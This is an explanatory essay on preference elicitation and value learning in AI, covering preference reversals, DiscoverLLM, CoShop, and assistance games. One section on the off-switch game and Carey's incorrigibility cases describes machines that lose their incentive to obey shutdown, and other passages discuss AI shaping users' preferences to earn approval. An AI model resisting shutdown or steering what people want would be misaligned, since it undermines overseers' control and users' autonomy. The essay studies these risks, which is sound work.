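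The casino experiment is strong evidence against the view that people have stable preferences and report them accurately. It is weaker evidence against the view that people have stable preferences but report them imperfectly, because the pricing task might have distorted the players' answers. A later study traced nearly two thirds of reversals to prices for the long shot that were too high compared with people's choices. But Slovic points out that this doesn't make the choices "true" and the prices false. Without a neutral way to measure what the players wanted, it is hard to show that they had a stable preference at all.

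The same pattern appears outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67 percent of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A system that asks Sarah to choose between two icons may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asks her to adjust a slider until the icons seem equally good.

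Later research found similar effects. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reviews studies in which irrelevant cues changed how people valued ordinary products, and challenges the assumption that people know their own tastes. The order in which people consider reasons can also affect their choices. *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) studied why people are less patient when asked to delay something than when offered the chance to get it sooner. Participants listed reasons for having the item immediately and reasons for waiting. The difference in patience appeared when they listed the reasons in the order people normally use for each decision, but disappeared when they used the reverse order.

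Some preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Slovic's conclusion concerns choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, where people have no ready list of preferences to consult. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews more recent research, reports that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. A question is unlikely to change Sarah's preference for the dark green her club has used for years, but it could well influence whether she wants a playful icon.

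### Training with users who lack answers

Most simulated users have a complete goal and reveal it when asked. Kim and colleagues built one that can't do this, as part of a training method called DiscoverLLM. They begin with a finished text or drawing. A language model lists its specific features, such as "includes a tabby cat", and makes each one more general, going from a tabby cat to a cat, then a pet, then an animal. It then arranges these intents in a tree, with the most general at the root. A simulated user may have several trees, such as one each for subject, tone and structure.

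At first, the simulated user has discovered only some of the roots. She can discover an intent only after the more general one above it, so "pet" has to come before "cat". She can voice only what she has discovered. If she knows she wants a pet but not which kind, she can ask for "another type of pet", but she can't answer "What type of pet?"

She discovers an intent when the assistant suggests it specifically or includes it in a draft. Near misses also count towards discovery. If she would like a cat and the assistant offers a dog and a rabbit, each adds 0.25 to a running total. The program picks a random threshold between 0 and 1, and when the total passes it, the intent moves from "undiscovered" to "emerging". She can then hint at it, perhaps by asking for a smaller animal. More near misses can move it from "emerging" to "discovered".

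The assistant gets a reward for each reply:

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

For most of the training, the penalty is 0.001 for every token beyond 250, up to a maximum of 1. A 650-token reply that leads the user to discover "pet" and "indoors" earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a short question she can't answer earns 0. Because one discovery is worth at least as much as the largest penalty, the assistant can show a long draft without a net loss if the draft helps.

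Kim and colleagues created training examples by having two models reply at each turn, one with instructions to explore the user's ideas and one without. The reply with the higher reward became an example to imitate. A small model trained only to imitate these examples offered options too often. In creative writing, 43 percent of its three-turn sequences consisted entirely of options and questions, whereas 91 percent of the untrained model's consisted entirely of single drafts. Training on comparisons between the better and worse replies produced a more even mixture of the two. Drafts are needed as well as options because a user often has to see one idea developed before she can discover a more specific preference.

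### Results with simulated and real users

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The table gives the percentage of intents that the simulated users discovered, excluding intents they discovered with every model or with none. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are not shares of everything the user wanted.

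| Model and task | Untrained | Instructed to support discovery | Trained, with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

An instruction to help users discover what they want lowered Llama's score on every task. Llama responded mainly by asking clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its score rose on both writing tasks. The instruction is therefore not enough if the model responds by asking more questions.

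This shows how much the choice of simulated user affects which assistant looks best. It is not independent evidence that real people can't answer such questions, because the researchers built that inability into the simulated users. *CollabLLM*, whose training had favoured clarifying questions, also scored below the untrained Llama on all three tasks.

Training helped in five of the six rows. Llama's score for technical writing only returned to its level without the instruction. The finished texts improved less than the discovery scores. In creative writing, Qwen's final text satisfied 30.8 percent of the most specific intents with the instruction alone and 33.7 percent after training. Kim and colleagues think five turns were too few and the options the models offered were too similar to help users find what they wanted.

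They also had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78 percent for the untrained version and 72 percent for the one that had only the instruction. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84 and 78 percent is one or two people. Users of the trained version also rated their finished texts higher on average and took no longer than the others.

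The participants' comments help explain the ratings. People found the untrained model followed commands but repeated itself. Some said the instructed Qwen gave them ideas of their own, but others felt it wasted time before starting. They praised the trained version's suggestions, although some found the options overwhelming or too standardised. The study can't show whether open questions are too hard for real users, because the instructed Qwen mostly offered options too.

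One participant said that the trained model "knew my needs". She might have said this because the model had found a preference she already had, or because it had suggested an idea that she came to like.

### Finding intents and making them

Kim and colleagues' simulated users can't help separate these possibilities, because everything such a user could come to want is in the tree before the conversation begins. The assistant can only help her discover branches that already exist. They state this assumption and say that their method models discovery rather than construction. They also acknowledge that some people start with no direction, and that an AI may then have more influence over what they end up wanting.

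DiscoverLLM also assumes that users never abandon an intent after discovering it. A real writer might ask for the dog in a story to be changed to a cat, read the new draft and decide that the story was better with the dog. No user in DiscoverLLM does this, so a model gets no practice in helping someone go back to an earlier choice.

Saracay and colleagues make similar assumptions in a shopping test called CoShop, even though they describe their users as constructing preferences. Each simulated shopper has a target product that a real person bought or rated highly, and its features determine what the shopper prefers. Like the participants in their sweater study, the shopper can state only some of these preferences without examples or a technical explanation. For instance, someone buying hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects which ground she can walk on safely.

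An assistant can do much worse if it treats every user as an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right product 94.3 percent of the time when it had all their preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 percent of the time with shoppers who could answer any question, and 27.7 percent with shoppers who also needed examples and explanations. All five models tested showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations. When the researchers replaced one model's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. Newer models may well explain more, but they would still be guiding shoppers to an answer the researchers had fixed beforehand.

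Fixing the answer helps in training because the model can't raise its reward by persuading the simulated user to want something easier to make. If developers instead rewarded the model for real users' approval, suggesting wants that are easy to satisfy could raise its reward. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that gets their agreement by changing what they want.

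### Two orders and two pictures

Suppose Sarah has not decided on the main element of her icon or its mood. If the system asks about mood first, it might illustrate each answer with a mountain, and she prefers the sober one. When it then asks about the main element, every picture is sober, and a mountain looks best to her. If the system asks about the main element first, she might choose a boot with bright laces. The pictures for the mood question then all show boots, and she prefers the playful one. The order of the questions therefore determines whether she ends up with a sober mountain or a playful boot. If she would sincerely approve of either, it is unclear which one she intended.

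Her approval can't settle this, because she would give it in both cases. It would help to show both icons side by side to many people in Sarah's position, half of whom had answered the questions in each order. There are three results to consider:

- **Most people choose the mountain, whichever order they had.** The mountain suits them better, and the other order led them to something acceptable but worse.
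- **People say that either icon is fine.** The choice was underconstrained, and nobody lost anything by getting one icon instead of the other.
- **People tend to choose the icon they had been led to.** The order of the questions affected what they now want.

In the last case, Sarah began the conversation wanting only an icon that suited her club, and both pictures do. Her preference for the one she helped to make formed during the conversation. However, people may choose the icon they spent time on simply because it is familiar, which weakens the comparison. Asking again a week later would show whether the preference lasts.

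DiscoverLLM could not produce the third result because its branches are independent and its users never give anything up. The order of the questions can therefore change how much a user discovers in five turns, but not which intents she could discover.

Real people are less predictable. Weber and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that the order of questions matters, although they studied decisions about waiting, not pictures. Ram and colleagues argue that the options matter too. When a system lets users select from generated candidates, they write, a different set "would have produced a different intent". They infer this from their understanding of such systems and did not test it on users.

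Experiments on whether AI influences people's preferences have had mixed results. Baumler and colleagues' participants, who edited a model's drafts of personal texts, ended up closer to the model's style and felt that the result represented them. Li and colleagues found no sign that answering a model's questions pushed people's judgements in one direction. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that receiving emotional support from an AI changed which kind of help people wanted, even when they had not chosen to receive it, though some of this change may be ordinary learning from experience. These results suggest that a finished draft influences people more than a question does, but no single study compared the two.

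### Influence that users can see and undo

A system can't avoid all influence on the user, even by refusing to suggest anything. An open question favours what she can already put into words, and if the system draws one icon, that becomes her starting point. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern it. Slovic describes a similar argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean, that doctors who explain treatments help to construct their patients' preferences. In his view, doctors should therefore do this consciously and avoid dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than the usual consent process.

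This suggests an answer to the worry about Sarah's two icons: a system may shape what she wants as long as she can see how it did so and undo the result. That is reasonable for an icon. If the system tells her that it suggested the boot and lets her return to the mountain, she is still free to reject the idea. But a button that restores the previous picture is not enough for her to see and undo the system's influence, and the systems in Ram and colleagues' review rarely provide what is needed.

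Most of these systems show users something and ask them to react, whether the user is undecided, indifferent or already certain. Ram and colleagues attribute this to how easily generative models can produce options. Seeing options helps an undecided user, but showing four palettes to Sarah, who already wants dark green, only gives the system a chance to influence her.

After a user and a system have revised an idea together, most of the systems keep only the result, without recording who contributed what. Ram and colleagues warn of induced intents, which are system suggestions that people may come to believe were their own ideas after repeated interactions. But CoExploreDS, a tool for exploring design problems, marks which parts of the intent came from the user and which from the system. Sarah's specification could likewise mark "dark green" as hers and "playful" as a suggestion she accepted.

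The systems also rarely distinguish a tentative wish from a firm one. In the vast majority of the 198 papers, the system acts on whatever the user communicates. Sarah's half-hearted click on "playful" then counts as much as her club's colour, and every later question builds on it. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system could preview a tentative choice and carry out only a firm one, or let users mark a choice as provisional. This would make undoing easier, because the system could reopen the tentative choices when Sarah dislikes the result.

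Even a clear record of a user's choices may not show what the user wants. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better reply from pairs of AI replies. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed them the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

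The experiment made swaps easy to miss. The replies were unfamiliar text about other people's questions, and participants could not see the two side by side when they explained their choice. In earlier studies of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and half of such changes. Sarah cares more about her icon and can see it throughout, but if the system recorded "playful" when she had meant "sober", she might still accept the entry as her own and even find a reason for it. Wu also cites studies in which such false feedback changed people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces, so an error that nobody notices can become a real preference.

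Kanwal and Tran propose judging influence partly by what the person thinks later, which they call reflective endorsement. This test would detect the influence if a system talked Sarah into a playful icon she regretted the following week. It can't detect every case, because the system may also have shaped the preferences she later judges the icon by. A better check would let her compare alternatives. Before she settles on the playful boot, the system could answer its own questions in the other order, show her the sober mountain as well, and let her choose.

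## Questioning as a way of learning what people value

When Sarah compares a sober mountain icon with a playful boot icon, the system learns which one she prefers. Li and colleagues suggest that their method of questioning could do more, helping to align AI models with "complex human preferences and values". If so, the method would be a form of value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want or value from evidence instead of having its designers write it down.

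Written goals often go wrong because a system can meet them in ways nobody intended. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, it can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then consider a robot that infers people's goals by watching them. They see two problems. A robot that sees people making coffee every morning should learn to help them get coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show where she keeps the spare beans.

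### Assistance games

Their alternative is a model now called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same setting and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the person's goal, much as θ\* represented Sarah's latent intent. The person knows θ, while the machine has only probabilities for the possible values of θ, which it updates as it observes what the person does.

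In a simplified version of one of their examples, the machine can make either 90 paperclips or 90 staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.2 with probability 0.4.

| What the machine does | Reward if θ = 0.8 | Reward if θ = 0.2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 72 | 18 | 50.4 |
| Makes staples | 18 | 72 | 39.6 |
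| Asks, then makes what the person prefers | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Asking is worth 72 − 50.4 = 21.6, so the machine should ask whenever answering burdens the person less than that. If it were already certain that θ is 0.8, asking would be worth nothing. This is the value of information again, but here the designers don't have to add a rule about asking, because a machine that maximises a reward it is uncertain about gains by finding out more.

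The game also gives the person a reason to teach the machine. In the original version, the person first makes two items herself, and the machine can also make 50 of each item. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she values paperclips very slightly more. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a machine that has no other information and assumes this is her best choice will infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1, so it will make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gains 4.1 later by giving up 0.02 at the start.

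For years, researchers could solve only very small games of this kind. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, and presents a method for an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that repeat many times.

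In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on assistance games recalls that they never gained much traction. By 2022, the default in commercial AI was to train a model on people's comparisons of outputs. The model did not act alongside a person or explicitly represent uncertainty about what the person wanted. The researcher thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models.

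### Learning while acting

In an assistance game, an AI system learns what a person wants and acts on it in a single process. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, defended this feature in a 2020 paper with colleagues and explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. He contrasts assistance games with two-part systems, in which one part works out the person's goal and the other then pursues it.

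In his main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three use the same crust. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that had to finish learning before acting could not form this plan, because the plan depends on an answer it will get only after making the crust.

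Combining the two parts also helps a system choose its questions. A household robot whose only aim is to learn Alice's goals might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because each answer tells it something about her. A robot that also plans what it will do can tell that the question about aliens is unlikely to matter, and ask it only if they arrive. It can also learn by watching. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking.

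The pie plan works because the crust doesn't depend on the filling. The agents in Gulati and colleagues' tests did much worse when they learned the goal late, because the work they had already done depended on it. A system can do little work on Sarah's icon in advance, so it loses almost nothing by asking first. Shah notes that the two approaches are equivalent when all the communication comes before all the action. He also says that the paper describes ideal agents and doesn't cover how to build one.

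### What the claim assumes

Suppose a system asks a user questions until it can make something that satisfies her. The claim that it has then learned her values has five premises:

1. What she values exists before the system asks about it.
2. Her answers reveal it.
3. It is among the possibilities the system considers.
4. The system acts to achieve it.
5. Satisfying it is what alignment requires.

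The first premise fails whenever the conversation itself creates the preference, as it can for an undecided user.

### Careless and strategic answers

In an assistance game, the person has no reason to give misleading answers, because the person and the machine have the same payoff. Real users may have such a reason, especially if several of them share a system. Suppose the system sets the playfulness of the club's icon, from 0 to 10, by averaging the members' answers. Sarah wants 6 and the treasurer wants 2, so honest answers give 4. If Sarah says 10, she gets the 6 she wants. The treasurer's best reply is then to say 0, so the system averages two false answers and gets 5, which neither of them wanted.

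Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing goals to later work. They suggest borrowing from mechanism design, the study of rules that work well even when people act in their own interest. In this example, if a third member votes, the system can use the middle answer instead of the average, and then nobody can gain by exaggerating. A single user may also hold back if she thinks the system serves someone else, for example by understating her budget to a shop's assistant.

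Careless answers are easier to handle if the mistakes are random. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) assume in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a person is more likely to choose an option the more she values it. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(value/β), where a higher β means more mistakes. If Sarah values the mountain at 1 and the boot at 0, she picks the mountain 88 percent of the time when β is 0.5 and 62 percent of the time when β is 2. Over many choices, her mistakes average out. Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with a correct model of such a person can do better by inferring her preferences from all her orders than by obeying each one.

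Systematic mistakes don't average out. If Sarah always clicks on the leftmost picture, she may like what it shows or just have a habit of clicking there. According to the researcher's retrospective, any behaviour could reflect a preference, a bias or a mixture, so a system can't separate them without further assumptions. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that a machine will confuse biases with preferences if it assumes that people know their own reward function. In Sarah's case, the system can shuffle the pictures, on the assumption that nobody cares about their position, but other biases are harder to rule out.

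Earlier work on assistance could account for biases that designers knew about beforehand. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes a system that treats a person's biases as unknown and assigns probabilities to them and to the person's goals. This helps with the biases that the designers thought to include.

A system can also read too much into an answer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) used demonstrations from real people, some teaching and others just doing a task. Machines that treated ordinary behaviour as a deliberate lesson identified the goal less accurately than machines that took deliberate lessons at face value. Even when people were teaching, taking their behaviour at face value worked at least as well as treating it as a lesson. If Sarah skips a question about lettering, the system should probably not take this as a hint.

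### When the truth is not among the possibilities

Questions can only shift probability among the possibilities a system considers. Suppose Sarah doesn't mind whether the icon is a flat drawing or a photograph, but she wants strong contrast so older members can see it clearly. The system considers only style. It starts with even odds and assumes that nine times out of ten she picks the style she prefers. In three comparisons, the flat drawing happens to have the stronger contrast, so she picks it each time.

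The odds that Sarah prefers flat drawings are now 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. Another question about style would be almost useless, so the system stops asking and produces a pale flat drawing. Sarah rejects it and picks a photograph with strong contrast. Her choice only lowers the odds to 81 to 1, so the system treats it as a mistake and makes another flat drawing. The system's confidence is correct given its assumptions, and more questions about style wouldn't help.

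Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. At each step, a person ordered one of ten actions, and the machine either obeyed or took the action it estimated she would prefer. Her preferences depended on ten features of the actions. A machine whose model left out some of these features obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A machine whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but did better than one that always obeyed. It eventually reached the best possible performance.

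This suggests that it is better to give a system too many features than too few. In the simulation, extra features did little harm because the person was giving orders anyway. A system that has to ask about each feature would burden the user more, so it might ask about only a few of the many features it considers.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. With one common estimation method, a machine should agree with almost any first order, because some set of preferences makes that order the best one. If it often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete. In their test, the machine obeyed the first ten orders while it checked for missing features, and kept obeying if it found signs of them. It did better than a machine without the check when features were missing, and just as well otherwise. A system for icons could likewise stop relying on its own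 estimates when a user's early answers don't fit any of them, and ask what it has overlooked.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a machine that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide whether it acts. Suppose its planned action would help her by 10 with probability 0.6 and harm her by 10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 2. Letting her decide has an expected value of 6 if she can tell which case it is and stops the harmful action. The machine's uncertainty about whether the action would help her therefore gives it a reason not to disable its off switch.

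That reason can disappear if the designers make a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases where errors in the set of possible rewards leave the machine with no incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argues for systems that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Carey's cases show that uncertainty isn't enough, because it also has to cover the right possibilities.

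According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether this conditional obedience is desirable or a flaw. Milli and colleagues give a good example in its favor: a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The car can only make this distinction if its model of people is roughly right, and Carey objects that designers can't count on that.

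A true goal that merely starts with a low probability is less of a problem, because enough answers can correct the error. But the system may calculate that the questions aren't worth asking, as it did with the luxury travellers.

### Finding hidden goals by asking

A complete set of possibilities doesn't guarantee success either. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether language models could find goals that a user had left out because of a mistaken belief about the situation. In the paper's example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from a checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

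The experiments used 500 planning problems from five standard domains, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each person had two to six goals, and the researchers removed one to five of them from the version given to the language model. They also gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation, so that her plan would fail. The model saw her plan, her beliefs and the true situation, and had to name all her goals. Her plan, as she imagined it, would achieve every goal but also produce many side effects she didn't care about.

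None of the models asked questions without being told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, and another language model, which had the list of true goals, answered them. The table shows how often, in percent, two models named all the right goals and no others when the final instruction was otherwise the same.

| Domain | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
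|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking helped Gemma greatly with stacking blocks and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen did worse after asking in four of the five domains. With a second wording of the instruction, asking improved Gemma's scores in every domain and Qwen's in three, though both had started from lower scores. The models didn't finish every problem, and the sets they finished differ somewhat between the two experiments, so small differences mean little.

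Part of the explanation is that the models attributed goals to people that they didn't have. Gemma added false goals to 17 percent of its answers without asking questions and to 33 percent after asking. For Qwen, the share rose from 11 to 36 percent. For example, a model might correctly learn that the person wants one block on top of another, but also include in the goal a block that only had to be moved out of the way.

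The simulated user was also unreliable. It sometimes wrongly said that the model's list of goals was complete, which makes asking look less useful than it is. At other times it listed all the goals outright, so the model only had to copy them, and this makes asking look more useful than it is. Sikes and Sreedharan did not measure how often either error happened.

These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The goals existed before the conversation, the simulated person had no reason to mislead, and the true goals were always among the possibilities. Even so, after asking questions, no model named exactly the right goals in more than 47 percent of the problems in any domain. A system can therefore ask relevant questions, get mostly useful answers and still draw the wrong conclusion.

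### A reward that stands in for the goal

Training can also direct a system towards something other than what the user values. M R and colleagues reward their assistant for recovering hidden details and show that maximising this reward also maximises the user's utility. This result depends on defining utility as a share of listed details and assuming that the assistant keeps everything the request already stated. If the assistant recovered the birds but dropped the caution sign, its reward would not fall. A user who cares mainly about whether the picture works as a whole values something that isn't on the list.

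In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it has no incentive to deceive her into thinking she got what she wanted. *AssistanceZero* presents this as an advantage over training on human feedback. But developers can't look up a real person's goal, so they have to train the system with substitutes, either simulated people whose goals are known or real people's ratings. A model that does well in such training may also have learned only how to behave in its training situations, without tracking its uncertainty about the person.

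One advantage of questions over ordinary training data is that the system gets the answers when it needs them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that training on preferences uses a snapshot from when developers collected the data, while users and the world keep changing.

### Requests that are clear but harmful

Suppose a landslide has closed the club's favourite trail, and a member asks for a notice saying that it is open. The system asks who will read the notice, what tone would suit them and what they might be worried about. The member answers sincerely and gets exactly the notice he wanted. The questions have made it more convincing and therefore more harmful, and hikers who believe it walk into danger.

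A request can also harm the user who makes it. Someone preparing for a hike might ask for a diet to lose ten kilos in two weeks. Questions about which foods she likes would make the diet easier to follow, but they wouldn't make it safer.

An assistance game doesn't prevent this, because it has only two players and both receive the person's reward, so other people's interests count only as far as that person cares about them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) discusses a possible limit called "personalisation within bounds", under which people can adapt a model to their liking unless this violates certain community values or rules. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should align AI with people's aspirations, proposes a stricter limit, a non-negotiable floor that would rule out many preferences people actually have.

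Both are proposals, and no experiment here shows how well they would work with a system that asks questions. But the trail notice example shows why some limit is necessary. The member can't speak for the hikers, so the system can't learn whether they accept the risk by asking him more questions. Asking what the notice is for might reveal that the trail is closed. That would help if he hadn't thought about the danger, but not if he were willing to lie.

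### Wanting a picture and holding a value

Sarah wants a mountain on dark green, a preference about a single icon. She may also believe that the club should make everyone feel welcome, which applies to posters, routes and membership fees too. That belief can give her a reason to reject something she likes. If she found out that colour-blind members couldn't make out the icon, she might change it even though she still thought it was the prettiest option.

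A system can give a user what she wants without learning why she wants it. She might pick dark green because her club has always used it, because it is cheap to print or because older members can see it clearly. Since all three reasons lead to the same choice, the system has to ask why she made it or find a case where the reasons conflict. For example, if she switches to orange when it becomes cheaper to print, she probably cared about the price.

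Much of the work on AI alignment treats preferences as if they were values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this approach, which its critics call preferentist: that preferences represent values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that aligning models with preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

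In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic, either as a description of people or as a standard for AI. They reject, among other ideas, the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as much as possible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises their argument as the claim that preferences are stand-ins for values, norms and reasons.

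This argument changes how we should interpret the data developers collect. When annotators choose the better of two outputs, they often judge how good each one is of its kind. Someone who picks the better of two hiking icons may have no use for either. Sarah's answers can also be judgements of this sort. She might reject thin lettering because nobody could read it on a phone, but most designers share that standard, and the system could have learned it without asking her. Only Sarah could have explained that she rejected a boot because the rival club has one.

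A defender of preferences could reply that values are just preferences with a wider scope. Sarah prefers clubs that welcome everyone, so a sufficiently detailed θ could include this. That fairly answers the claim that preferences can't represent values at all, but it doesn't help a system that has only asked about icons, because her answers may fit many different wider preferences. It also doesn't settle which preference should take priority when she likes an icon that some members can't see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes values and preferences as forming a hierarchy, and criticises training that treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference as the same kind of feedback. Kanwal and Tran likewise point out that if preferences have several layers, it is unclear which a system should follow.

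*Position* agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that alignment is more than matching preferences, but disagrees about the remedy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards negotiated by the people affected. *Position* objects that even consistent preferences that a community regards as legitimate can damage society, and that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. This objection is serious if the negotiation has no limits. But fixed minimum standards raise a similar difficulty, since somebody has to decide what they are. Asking users what they want can inform the negotiation or the choice of minimum standards, but it can't replace either.

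Moral views may also be harder than tastes to learn by asking, since open-ended questions had no advantage over written descriptions in Li and colleagues' test about stealing bread. The researchers wrote the moral cases to draw on several ethical theories, including ones based on duties, consequences and virtues, so someone might say that stealing is wrong but make an exception for a person taking back bread stolen from them. This was one experiment on one moral question, so the difference may not hold for others.

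### When questioning works as value learning

The best candidates are values that people already hold and that apply to a limited range of decisions. Suppose Sarah's club wants an AI system to design all its notices, and she has long insisted that every member should be able to read them. Questions could teach the system this value under the following conditions:

- **She answers sincerely and can explain her reasons.** The system also varies how it presents the options, so that a habit such as clicking on the left doesn't look like a preference.
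- **She can add considerations the system lacks.** When her answers don't fit any of its possibilities, it becomes less confident and follows her instructions instead of dismissing them as mistakes.
- **Its objective depends on what she decides in new cases.** Collecting many details or getting quick approval isn't enough.
- **Other people's interests limit what it will do.** These limits come from outside the conversation, because her answers can't establish what the other members would accept.
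- **It treats what it has learned as provisional.** She may change her mind when she sees how a rule works in practice.

The club could test the third condition by having the system predict, after its questions, Sarah's decisions about twenty new notices, including some where readability conflicts with price or with the club's traditional green. She would judge the notices without seeing the predictions. If the system predicted only the easy cases correctly, it would have learned which notices she usually likes. The club would have good evidence that it had learned what she values about them if it also predicted her decisions in the conflicting cases and gave reasons that she recognised as her own.
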